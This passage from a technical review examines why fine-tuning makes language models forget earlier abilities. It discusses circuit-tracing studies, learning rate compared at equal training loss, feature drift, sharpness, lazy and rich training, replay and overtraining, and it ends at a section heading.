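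The optimiser may explain part of the gap. The compiled models were trained without Adam, so their steps grew with the gradient, and the sorting model's weights could have changed more at the same nominal learning rate.

Compiled networks may also break more easily than trained ones, because each operation depends on a few exact weights and the compiler builds no spare copies. Trained transformers often have some redundancy. In GPT-2 small, for instance, certain attention heads compensate when researchers disable the heads that normally perform a task. If the mechanisms in a language model vary in redundancy, raising the learning rate would probably break the fragile ones first and leave others working. Results from two tiny programs can't confirm this, but they make it seem unlikely that any one learning rate is safe for every mechanism.

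### Longer training on a language model's circuit

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, isolated the effect of training length by keeping the other settings fixed. They used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads per layer, and studied a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", the model should continue with "Rebecca". Earlier researchers had identified which heads do this. Some detect that Mark appears twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

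Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on correct examples of this task for 1 to 100 epochs. Its preference for the right name over the wrong one, measured as the difference between their logits, rose from 6.3 after one epoch to 26.8 after a hundred. The circuit grew from 1.92% to 2.68% of the model, but the added components contributed very little by the end. In the fully fine-tuned model, the original components alone came within 0.41 of the larger circuit's score of 26.65.

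A hundred epochs of fine-tuning strengthened the old mechanism instead of replacing it. This is good evidence that training length alone needn't overwrite a mechanism, although the test was mild because training on the new data rewarded exactly what the circuit already did.

The result was different when the fine-tuning data conflicted with the circuit. In one experiment, Chhabra and colleagues replaced the correct final name with a random one. After three epochs, the heads that had copied the correct name could no longer do so. For a sentence in which the answer was "Mary", the model gave that name a score of 21.7, barely ahead of "Elizabeth" at 21.4, and more training weakened even that preference. The circuit's own heads had changed, and the researchers found no new component suppressing an intact circuit.

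This goes against the wrapper account. It also suggests that training length alone doesn't determine the damage, since three epochs on conflicting data damaged the mechanism more than a hundred epochs on compatible data. The damage may not have been permanent, because Chhabra and colleagues report that a few epochs on correct examples restored the mechanism.

### Rewired circuits on tasks the model could not do

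GPT-2 was about 98% accurate at identifying indirect objects before fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that this makes the task a poor guide to ordinary fine-tuning, where developers usually want to improve something the model does badly. They chose arithmetic, number sequences, least common multiples and simple linear functions instead. A pretrained model got 46.9% of additions and subtractions right with numbers up to 100, and 9.9% with numbers up to 500. Full fine-tuning raised these scores to 96.8% and 63.6%.

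Their main experiments used Pythia-1.4B, with GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B for comparison. They treated each model as a network of components (nodes) joined by connections (edges). To score an edge, they estimated how much the output would change if the signal along it came from an altered question, such as one with a minus sign in place of a plus. The highest-scoring 5% of edges formed the circuit. They repeated the search at a series of checkpoints and counted the nodes and edges that had entered or left the circuit since the previous checkpoint.

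Relative to the size of the starting circuit, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes, so the components stayed much the same while the connections between them changed. New and deleted edges were concentrated in the middle layers, and the earliest layers hardly changed. Earlier studies, including Prakash and colleagues' work on tracking objects in boxes, had reported mainly that circuits gained a few extra components.

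A count of edges probably exaggerates the difference. Many edges will have scores close to the 5% cutoff, and a tiny change in the weights can push one out of the circuit and another in. An edge that leaves and later returns counts as two changes, even though the circuit ends where it began. Wang and colleagues found that their circuits were fairly stable when they altered some of the questions, but they did not measure how many edges change under training that leaves the mechanism intact.

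An experiment with a version of LoRA gives better evidence that the changes weren't just noise. It gave more trainable capacity to the five layers whose edges had changed most. On addition and subtraction up to 300, this model scored 82.7%, compared with 77.5% for a model with five randomly chosen layers. On number sequences, the scores were 92.2% and 81.7%. The layers whose edges changed most evidently mattered for learning the task.

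The larger difficulty is that the rewired circuit may not have supported a working ability in the first place. A circuit found in a model that gets nine out of ten sums wrong isn't a working mechanism for addition, and replacing it needn't destroy anything of value. In a related point about choosing which parameters to train, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Interpretability* that the parameters that look important before fine-tuning on a new task can differ drastically from those that matter afterwards, because interpretability methods can only find an ability that already exists. Large circuit changes on a new task may therefore mean that fine-tuning built a new mechanism rather than overwrote an old one. Telling the two apart would require tracking the circuit for some other ability that the model had before and might have lost, which Wang and colleagues didn't do.

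Their training runs were also short, at about 100 to 500 steps (two to four epochs with 32 examples per step). Most of the LoRA runs used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, while full fine-tuning used 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶. Both methods produced more edge changes than node changes, but this doesn't show whether the rate matters, because LoRA trains different parameters and its rates aren't comparable with those for full fine-tuning. Within each method, the rate sometimes changed along with the task. For example, full fine-tuning used 8 × 10⁻⁶ for numbers up to 100 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for numbers up to 500.

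Training length is a little easier to examine, because Wang and colleagues searched for circuits throughout each run. They found fewer circuit changes between checkpoints as accuracy rose. If long runs kept overwriting mechanisms at a constant pace, we would expect the number of changes to stay about the same. But we can't learn much about long training from a run of 500 steps, and a learning rate that decays towards zero would slow the changes by itself.

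### A "breaking point" in Qwen2.5-3B

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (May 2026) reported something closer to a threshold in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, to answer science questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produced 64 answers to each question, and training made the correct ones more likely.

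They looked for circuits among the model's 576 attention heads. They took a chemistry question and altered the molecule, the order of the answers or the task type. Then they copied the outputs that some heads produced on the altered question into the model as it processed the original. The circuit was a set of heads that could switch the model's answer to the one for the altered question. They ran this search separately on the base model and each trained model.

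| Model | Heads in circuit | Share of all heads | Base-circuit heads still in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 297 | 51.6% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 265 | 46.0% | about 52% |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 51.4% | about 68% |

In the runs that reached high scores on the new task, supervised fine-tuning kept 63.5% of the base circuit after one epoch and 59.0% after two, while reinforcement learning kept 69.8% and 72.5%. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also grouped models by their accuracy on the science questions, with cutoffs at 50% and 65%. The two methods preserved similar amounts of the circuit at low accuracy, but reinforcement learning preserved 15.8 percentage points more at the highest accuracy. They describe this as a "breaking point", after which supervised fine-tuning shifts from changing the circuit conservatively to reorganising it aggressively.

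Three accuracy groups can't show a sudden break, however. A steady decline that was steeper for supervised fine-tuning would produce much the same result.

The overlap figures are also weaker evidence than they look, because each circuit contains about half of all the heads. A random set of 265 heads would include about 46% of the base circuit, only slightly less than the supervised model's 52%. Either two epochs of training replaced nearly the whole circuit, which would be surprising in a model that still answered questions competently, or the search doesn't reliably find the same heads. A second search of the unchanged base model would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one. The 68% for reinforcement learning is further above its chance level of 51%, so the difference between the methods may well be real even if the figures overstate the damage.

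According to the description of the method, the reinforcement learning model started from the supervised one. If its circuit then contained more of the original heads than the supervised model's did, some heads must have left the circuit and come back. Rojas Nunez and colleagues likewise suggest that reinforcement learning may restore disrupted parts of a circuit. But heads that return so easily were probably unused for a while, not overwritten. The starting point is uncertain, however, because the paper's account of the training runs also describes both methods as starting with the full base circuit.

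They also report that the reinforcement learning model had the larger KL divergence from the base model on the tasks used to test forgetting, yet preserved more of the circuit and more of its earlier abilities. KL divergence here measures how far the trained model's probabilities for possible answers are from the base model's. This unexpected result is hard to reconcile with the common explanation that reinforcement learning forgets less because it keeps a model's outputs closer to where they started. But the paper gives no KL values and no scores on the tests of earlier abilities, so readers can't judge the size of either difference.

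Like Wang and colleagues, Rojas Nunez and colleagues examined the circuit for the fine-tuning task. The abilities a model might forget, such as following instructions and writing code, presumably depend partly on other circuits, which they didn't trace. The study therefore shows that forgetting was associated with changes in the chemistry circuit, but not that fine-tuning overwrote the mechanisms behind the forgotten abilities.

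The study reports training for two epochs, but not the learning rate or the number of steps. It defines the breaking point by accuracy on the new task, but a higher learning rate, a longer run or easier questions could each have raised that accuracy. Neither of these circuit studies varied the learning rate alone. Rofin and colleagues did, in four models of about a billion parameters each, and compared the results at the same training loss.

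## The case that learning rate matters even at equal training loss

A model fine-tuned at a high learning rate may forget more simply because it has learned more of the new task. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results from full fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on satellite images at four learning rates. The share of its earlier accuracy that CLIP kept fell with each increase in the rate, from 55.0% to 3.7%. These results don't show whether the higher rates themselves caused the forgetting or the model had just learned more of the new task in those runs. Rofin and colleagues compared runs at equal training loss to separate the two explanations.

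### Four models compared at equal loss

They fine-tuned OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3 on the preferred replies in Anthropic-HH, a dataset of paired chatbot replies in which people marked the one they preferred. Each step used 256 examples and the AdamW optimiser without weight decay. The learning rate stayed constant after 20 steps of warm-up. A run ended when the loss on held-out data had failed to improve at three checks, 500 steps apart, or after 30,000 steps.

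To measure forgetting, they averaged accuracy on six multiple-choice tests that have little to do with chatting. Three contain science questions, and the other three cover everyday physical reasoning, choosing the likely continuation of a passage, and working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to. They tested checkpoints throughout each run and plotted the average score against the training loss.

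All four models lost some general ability. At any given training loss, the models trained at higher learning rates had lower scores. Part of the drop from the base model could come from the test format, because the fine-tuned models were tested with a chat template and the base models weren't. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between learning rates, since every fine-tuned model had the same template.

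The results were less clear on a second dataset, the instruction-following mixture Tülu 3. Rofin and colleagues call them qualitatively similar, but most of the curves are nearly flat because the models forgot quickly at the start and then changed little as the training loss kept falling. On this data, a comparison at equal loss mostly reflects forgetting from the first steps.

Marek and Cho found the same effect in much smaller models of six million parameters. They pretrained the models on English until all had the same loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish at different learning rates, again to a fixed loss. Lower fine-tuning rates did less damage to the models' English. The benefit shrank as the rate fell, and below some point a lower rate only made training slower.

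### Measuring feature drift

Rofin and colleagues also asked whether higher learning rates caused more feature drift. They measured drift with the mean principal angle, which they computed layer by layer, giving both models the same text.

The calculation starts by putting the layer's activations into a matrix, with one row per token, and subtracting the average from each column. A singular value decomposition then finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the activations vary along them. The top k directions become the rows of a matrix Q, one for each model, and the drift is

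MPA = (1/k) Σᵢ arccos σᵢ(Q_base Q_FTᵀ)

where σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the product. Each singular value is the cosine of an angle between the two sets of directions. The average reaches π/2, or about 1.57 radians, when the two sets have nothing in common.

Suppose k = 1 and the fine-tuned model's main direction is tilted 30 degrees from the base model's. The product is then a single number, cos 30° ≈ 0.87, and the drift is 0.52 radians. If k = 2 and the models share the other direction exactly, the average angle falls to 0.26 radians.

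In their experiments, the angle grew throughout fine-tuning, and at any fixed training loss it was larger for higher learning rates. The measure is limited because it gives all k directions equal weight, however much the activations vary along each. It also doesn't detect changes within the subspace, so two features could swap directions and the angle would still be zero.

As a check, Rofin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on Gemma 3. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers can often interpret individual features. The team ran the base and fine-tuned models' activations at four layers through ready-made autoencoders with about 16,000 features, then measured the distance between the resulting feature values. This distance correlated almost perfectly with the mean principal angle,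 and higher learning rates again produced more change at equal loss.

Because the two measures agree, the result is unlikely to depend on a quirk of the angle measure. But both start from the same activations and reduce the change to one number, so they don't show which features changed or whether any particular ability depended on those features.

### The cost of one large step

To explain the pattern, Rofin and colleagues took each update in the first 100 steps of fine-tuning and moved the weights gradually from their values before it to their values after it, measuring loss and drift along the way. Drift grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, while the loss fell more and more slowly.

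To see why learning rate matters even at equal training loss, suppose a step of size s lowers the loss by s − s²/2 and adds s units of drift.

| Step size | Fall in loss | Drift | Drift per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.5 | 4.00 |

The last column equals 1/(1 − s/2). A step of 1.0 causes almost twice as much drift per unit of loss reduction as a step of 0.2, but going from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces this ratio very little. This agrees with Marek and Cho's observation of diminishing benefit at low rates. A step of 1.5 lowers the loss no more than a step of 0.5 does, because it goes past the lowest point and partway up the other side.

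Rofin and colleagues conclude that, over many steps, training at a higher learning rate must cause more drift for the same total fall in loss. This conclusion doesn't follow from the single-step result alone.

### From one update to a whole run

The formula in the example describes a bowl, and on a fixed bowl small steps end up causing as much drift as one large step. One step of 1.0 reaches the bottom, lowering the loss by 0.5 and drifting by 1. The first step of 0.2 causes little drift for the amount it lowers the loss, but the slope is gentler afterwards, so each later step lowers the loss less. By the time the small steps approach the bottom, they have also lowered the loss by about 0.5 and drifted by about 1.

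Small steps reduce drift only if each update starts down a new slope. Training on batches partly meets this condition, because each batch has a slightly different loss and moves the weights in a slightly different direction. If each step of 0.2 started down a new slope, five steps would lower the loss by 0.9 with at most 1.0 units of drift. With steps of 1.0, the same reduction would take 1.8 units of drift.

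Whether that difference remains depends on how successive drifts combine. If they all point the same way, they add, and the high-rate run drifts 1.8 times as far. If their directions are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the totals grow with the square root of the number of steps, to about 0.45 for the low-rate run and 1.34 for the high-rate run. The high-rate run then drifts three times as far, so random cancellation strengthens the argument. The argument would fail if large steps mostly reversed one another, as they might when a model bounces between the sides of a narrow valley in the loss.

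The trajectories suggest that most drift accumulates early. In OLMo 1, the angle rose rapidly in the opening steps and was already larger at higher learning rates. It then grew slowly, and the order of the learning rates did not change. The single-step measurements cover only the first 100 steps. They are consistent with the early period, when most of the gap between learning rates opened, but they can't explain what happened over the thousands of steps that followed.

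Other work also points to partial cancellation. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured how much moving a model's weights changed its outputs, relative to a random movement of the same size. In supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B, this ratio fell as the weights moved further from their starting point, at all three learning rates tested.

Random cancellation could be enough to produce the effect that Rofin and colleagues found. In Luo and colleagues' grammar experiments, representation measurements at three learning rates lined up when plotted against steps × rate². Marek and Cho found that, for low rates, steps × rate was about constant at equal loss, so raising the rate tenfold should also raise steps × rate² tenfold at a given loss. However, representations in Luo and colleagues' models stayed intact long after the behaviour had changed, whereas Rofin and colleagues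 saw drift almost immediately. Their different measures may explain this. Rofin and colleagues used the mean principal angle, which registers any rotation of the subspace, while Luo and colleagues tested whether the model still treated particular grammar rules as interchangeable.

Two models can have the same training loss and be at very different distances from the base model, so a high learning rate may do more damage at equal loss because it moves the weights further. If the updates cancel randomly and steps × rate is held constant, the distance grows with the square root of the rate, so a tenfold higher rate would move the weights about three times as far. Rofin and colleagues say that larger weight updates can't trivially explain the extra forgetting, since all the runs reached the same training loss, but showing that the rate has an effect of its own would also require comparing runs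 at equal distance.

### Sharpness and the limit on stable steps

Whether a step counts as large depends on how sharply the loss curves. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, define sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Sharpness measures the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

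For a bowl with curvature a, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηa, where η is the learning rate. With a curvature of 20 and a learning rate of 0.09, the factor is −0.8, so the weights overshoot the bottom at every step but get closer to it. At a learning rate of 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and they move further away with each step. The boundary is at ηa = 2, so training is stable only while the curvature, also called sharpness, stays below 2/η. In the table above, the curvature is 1, so a step of 2 would leave the loss unchanged.

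For other curvatures, the drift factor becomes 1/(1 − as/2). It depends only on the product of curvature and step size, so doubling the curvature, or sharpness, has the same effect as doubling the step size. Rofin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they kept the fine-tuning learning rate fixed and started from successive pretraining checkpoints, which grow sharper during pretraining. Starting from a sharper checkpoint changed the loss and drift curves in the same way as raising the learning rate.

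Training is less prone to diverge in real networks than in the bowl. Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained on the full dataset at every step, sharpness tended to rise to about 2/η and then stay near that value. The loss fluctuated in the short term but kept falling overall. They call this regime the edge of stability. With small random batches, sharpness doesn't settle at that value, but the learning rate and batch size still strongly influence it.

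Adam changes the limit again, because it rescales the step for each weight. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, give the threshold for the rescaled sharpness as

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where γ is the weight decay and β₁ controls how long Adam's average of past gradients lasts. With the common setting β₁ = 0.9 and no weight decay, this is 38/η. The ordinary sharpness can keep rising even when the rescaled one has stopped, as *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out. For the AdamW runs of Rofin and colleagues, the 2/η limit is therefore an analogy and doesn't supply a number that a developer could use as a cutoff.

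Kalra and colleagues measured a more practical limit in OLMo-2 7B, the largest fine-tuning update that doesn't raise the loss on pretraining data. They then trained the model on a billion tokens, varying the learning rate and the mixture of mathematics and pretraining text. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, held up best at learning rates below the limit. But scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, usually improved most at rates above it, with little pretraining text in the mixture.

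### Lazy and rich training

Rofin and colleagues describe low-rate fine-tuning as lazy and high-rate fine-tuning as rich. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the model behaves almost like a linear function of them:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the starting point, and the gradient there determines how each change affects the output. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024) explains that in lazy training, the model learns by recombining features it already has, and its internal representations hardly change. In rich training, the features themselves change to suit the task. This usually helps a network that starts from random weights, and *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) reports that image networks performed worse when trained lazily. But if a model already has good pretrained features, lazy training may protect them.

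Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, tested this idea on image classifiers that learned groups of classes one after another. They varied a setting that moves a network continuously from lazy (near 0) to rich (1). Forgetting stayed low up to roughly 0.1 and then rose sharply, though where it rose depended on how similar the tasks were. The setting rescales the network's output as well as its learning rate, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate. But in a separate experiment, long training and fairly large learning rates also pushed networks out of the lazy regime.

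That makes it plausible that low-rate fine-tuning of a language model is lazy, but Rofin and colleagues infer it from the small drift and don't compare the model with its linear approximation. Luo and colleagues made that comparison in their grammar experiments. The linear version dropped the simplest of the unwanted rules at the same pace as the real model, and then the two diverged. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps training lazy in another way, with a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their original values.

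The labels "lazy" and "rich" are also rather coarse. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that networks can learn features in different ways that all count as rich. Two runs with high learning rates could both leave the lazy regime but damage different abilities.

### A small network that loses unused features

None of this explains why large steps should remove features that the new task doesn't need. To explain that, Rofin and colleagues used a two-layer diagonal network, one of the simplest models in which features can be learned. It makes a prediction by adding up the input features, each multiplied by a weight β = u × v. Because each weight is the product of two trainable numbers, the network can train in a lazy or a rich regime. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) showed that small initial weights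 lead to the rich regime and large ones to the lazy regime. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that the part of an ordinary ReLU network's training dynamics that governs the size of the weights has the same form as in the diagonal network.

The network had 100 features. The pretrained model used one block of them, and the new task used another block that partly overlapped with it. There were fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights could fit the data perfectly, including some that kept features only the pretrained model had used. Rofin and colleagues trained the network on small random batches until the loss was nearly zero. With a small learning rate it stayed close to the pretrained features, while with a large one it lost many of the features that the new task didn't use.

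The arithmetic for one feature shows how this can happen. Let z be the learning rate times the gradient with respect to β. An update replaces u with u − zv and v with v − zu. Suppose u and v both start at 1, so β = 1, and two batches push the feature equally hard in opposite directions.

With z = 0.5, the first push lowers u and v to 0.5, and the opposite push multiplies them by 1.5, to 0.75. Their product β is now 0.56, so the feature has lost 44% of its weight even though the two pushes were equal and opposite. With steps a fifth as large, z = 0.1, and a pair of pushes leaves u and v at 0.99. Five such pairs, which match the total size of the larger pushes, leave β at 0.90. The training error pulls the feature's weight back up if the task needs the feature, but little restores the weight if it doesn't.

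*(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version for networks whose initial predictions are zero. Each update multiplies u² − v² by 1 − z², and the network ends up roughly where infinitely small steps from smaller initial weights would have taken it. Small initial weights mean rich training, so larger steps push the network towards the rich regime. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) likewise finds that large noisy steps in these networks drive the weights of unneeded features towards zero.

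The random batches matter, because Even and colleagues found that with the full dataset at every step, large steps could instead penalise the features that the task needed. Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) showed in *Mind the Drift* that this doesn't always happen either, because large steps have a second effect, which builds up early in training and can counteract the first. Language models train on random batches, so the random-batch case is the closer comparison, but the theory doesn't cover an optimiser like Adam. The diagonal network shows that large steps can erase unused features at equal training loss, but it can't establish that this is why billion-parameter models forget.

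### Limits of the comparison

The matched-loss experiments used models with about a billion parameters, and the largest model in which Rofin and colleagues measured drift had three billion. They argue that this is large enough, because models of this size clearly forget. That argument is reasonable for studying the mechanism, but the experiments don't show how large the effect is in models with more spare capacity.

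Rounding could also exaggerate the benefit of a low learning rate, because 16-bit weights can lose small updates. Shiromani calculated that if training keeps the weights only in bf16, 99% of the weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B could never move at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 36–46% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. A low-rate run in this format would preserve features partly because most of the network was frozen. Keeping a more precise copy of the weights during training avoids the problem. Rofin and colleagues don't specify the format in their description of the training.

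Two models with equal training loss may also perform quite differently on new examples. Rofin and colleagues matched training loss deliberately, to study how models differ when they have solved the same optimisation problem equally well, but they trained until the models overfitted. If the low-rate model is worse at the new task, some of its advantage disappears. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that a fixed small rate severely reduced new-task performance. Rofin and colleagues accept that their results can't show developers how to balance new-task performance against preserving pretrained mechanisms.

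The hardest step is inferring a change in mechanisms from a change in representations. A wrapper that writes its output along a new direction would increase the mean principal angle and change the sparse autoencoder results, even if the old circuit still worked perfectly. Lower scores on the six tests don't settle whether the mechanisms changed either, because Rofin and colleagues didn't trace the circuits behind those tests. They also didn't try reverse fine-tuning. A natural next experiment would be to reverse fine-tune a high-rate and a low-rate model with the same fine-tuning loss and count the steps each needs to recover.

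## The case that capacity, data and pretraining matter more

The matched-loss experiments compared learning rates while holding the base model and data fixed. Marek and Cho also varied the model and data, and found that they could fine-tune small models at high learning rates with little forgetting. Other researchers have found that two base models can forget very different amounts when fine-tuned at the same learning rate. On this view, the learning rate matters less than the fine-tuning data and the state of the model before fine-tuning.

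### Replay and spare capacity

Replay means training on old material alongside the new. Marek and Cho add a second term to the loss:

L = L_new + λ · L_replay

L_new is the usual next-token loss on the new data, and λ sets how strongly the old material counts. They tried two versions of the replay term. One is the next-token loss on old text. The other is the KL divergence between the base model's predictions and the fine-tuned model's, averaged over every position in the old text:

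KL = Σ p_base(v) · log [p_base(v) / p_new(v)]

The sum runs over every possible next token v. Suppose the base model gives three candidate words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the fine-tuned model gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.27. If it gives the same probabilities as the base model, the divergence is zero and the old text has no effect on the weights. The next-token version uses only the word that actually comes next, and raises its probability even when the two models already agree. On text sampled from the base model, these updates cancel on average, so both versions have the same expected gradient, but the next-token gradient is noisier.

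Developers often lack access to a model's pretraining data, but the model can generate a substitute. Marek and Cho taught a two-million-parameter model addition, digit reversal, digit sorting and modular addition, one after another. Ordinary training on each new task wiped out the model's accuracy on the earlier ones, but replaying examples it had generated itself prevented any forgetting. They then pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of general text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. KL replay led to the least forgetting, whether the replayed text was real or self-generated. LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

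Replay also made high learning rates usable. Marek and Cho trained a small English model on Spanish, mixing old and new text in each batch. The model reached its target loss on Spanish much sooner at a high rate, and replay prevented the damage that such a rate otherwise did to its English.

In their largest test, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Given only the marker that begins a text, the model wrote passages resembling its pretraining data, including research abstracts and Python code. KL replay on these passages almost completely prevented its scores from dropping on three tests of science and general knowledge. Olmo 3's pretraining data worked equally well in place of these passages, but only with the KL term. With the next-token loss, the Olmo 3 data caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model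 was now learning a second new distribution.

These experiments measured outputs and didn't examine circuits. Replay keeps the old mechanism in use, which probably helps preserve it, but a different mechanism that gave the same predictions would keep the KL term just as low. An average over sampled text is also a weak measure of abilities that the samples rarely require.

Replay stopped working when the model had no spare capacity. Marek and Cho pretrained two six-million-parameter models, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on about 17,000, or 100 billion tokens in all. With KL replay, the first model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. In the second, every gain in Spanish came with some loss in English, and changing λ only changed how much. Earlier estimates put a transformer's storage at two to four bits per parameter, so a model this small can hold perhaps 1.5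 to 3 megabytes. Such a model couldn't reach a low loss on both languages even when they trained it on both from the start, so the fine-tuning settings didn't cause the limit.

Two further experiments supported the same conclusion. Among models of the same size, longer pretraining led to more forgetting, and among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less. Some of the small or heavily trained models never reached the target loss on Spanish with a strong KL penalty, and although they all reached it with a weak one, they lost much of their English.

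It's unclear how close real models are to this limit. Most of the experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer, and Marek and Cho inferred spare capacity from size and pretraining loss because they couldn't measure it directly. The seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had about 850 tokens per parameter, between their two extremes. But token count is a poor measure of how much information a model has stored, because web text is so repetitive.

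### Longer pretraining can make models more fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reported in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that too much pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH and chose the best learning rate for each. The base model improved throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning, though, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on science questions. Its overall performance fell to that of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

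The researchers didn't find the effect in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That fits the capacity explanation, since the larger model had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller one.

These checkpoints came from a single pretraining run, so the later ones also had lower learning rates. To separate the effect of pretraining length from that of the learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the rate to zero by the end of every run. They then either added random noise to the weights or fine-tuned them at a fixed learning rate. In both cases, the same treatment raised the loss on pretraining text more in models that had been pretrained longer. Fine-tuning moved the weights a distance roughly proportional to the learning rate, regardless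 of how long pretraining had lasted. A move of the same size therefore damaged the longer-trained models more.

One explanation comes from a two-layer linear network, which learns features one at a time during pretraining, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pretraining loss by σ². If noise of variance γ² is then added to the weights, the same feature raises the expected loss by 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, this increase is 0.5σ. A feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and the noise raises it by only 1, so learning the feature still helps. A feature of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.09 but the noise raises it by 0.15, so the noisy network would have done better without it. Each weak feature learned late in pretraining therefore makes the network more sensitive to noise. The network has enough capacity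 to fit its whole pretraining task, so a model can become fragile without running out of capacity.

### Learning rate decay and sharpness

Rofin and colleagues think the main cause of overtraining is learning rate decay during pretraining. A lower rate raises the maximum sharpness at which training is stable, so the model can settle where the loss curves more steeply, and later fine-tuning does more damage.

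Computing the sharpness of a large model directly is impractical, so the researchers estimated it by adding a tiny amount of random noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. On a 14-million-parameter model, this estimate closely followed the true value.

The most informative cases were SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, whose developers held the pretraining rate constant for most of the run and lowered it only near the end. Sharpness stayed flat in both models while the rate was constant, then rose steeply once the rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps each. Forgetting at high fine-tuning rates and feature drift both increased suddenly at the checkpoints where the pretraining rate started to decay.

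Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that the striking timing is only correlational evidence and can't prove that the decay caused the sharpening. Developers often change the data mixture around the same time, which could also contribute. In their one direct test, decay did not produce the predicted sharpening. They continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with decay to zero over the second half. Sharpness was similar in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that switching to different pretraining data disturbed it. Both explanations are plausible, and a thousand steps of decay is very little after 3.8 million steps of pretraining.

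Studies that deliberately changed the pretraining recipe provide better causal evidence. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used an optimiser called SAM. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours regions where the loss stays low nearby, but roughly doubles the computation per step. The paper compares forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a simpler change, leaving out learning rate decay altogether.

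| Change to pretraining | Model | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM throughout | 60 million parameters | similar or worse loss | pretraining loss rose by 0.1 instead of 0.5 (code) |
| SAM for a final 50 billion tokens | OLMo-2-1B | 42.9 instead of 43.2 on average | 31% less forgetting (mathematics) |
| Decay over the last 5% of steps instead of 20% | 60 million parameters | worse loss | less forgetting (code) |
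| No decay | 8 billion parameters | 0.8 points lower | 1.1 points higher |

Watts and colleagues also found that higher peak learning rates in pretraining reduced later forgetting, even when they made the base model worse. A low learning rate therefore protects old abilities when used in fine-tuning but makes them easier to lose when used in pretraining.

The results vary. SAM did not reduce forgetting in OLMo-2-1B after fine-tuning on music. The last row of the table compares overall scores after fine-tuning, which combine new and old skills. The corresponding gain for a one-billion-parameter model was only 0.3 points.

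### Saturation or sharpness

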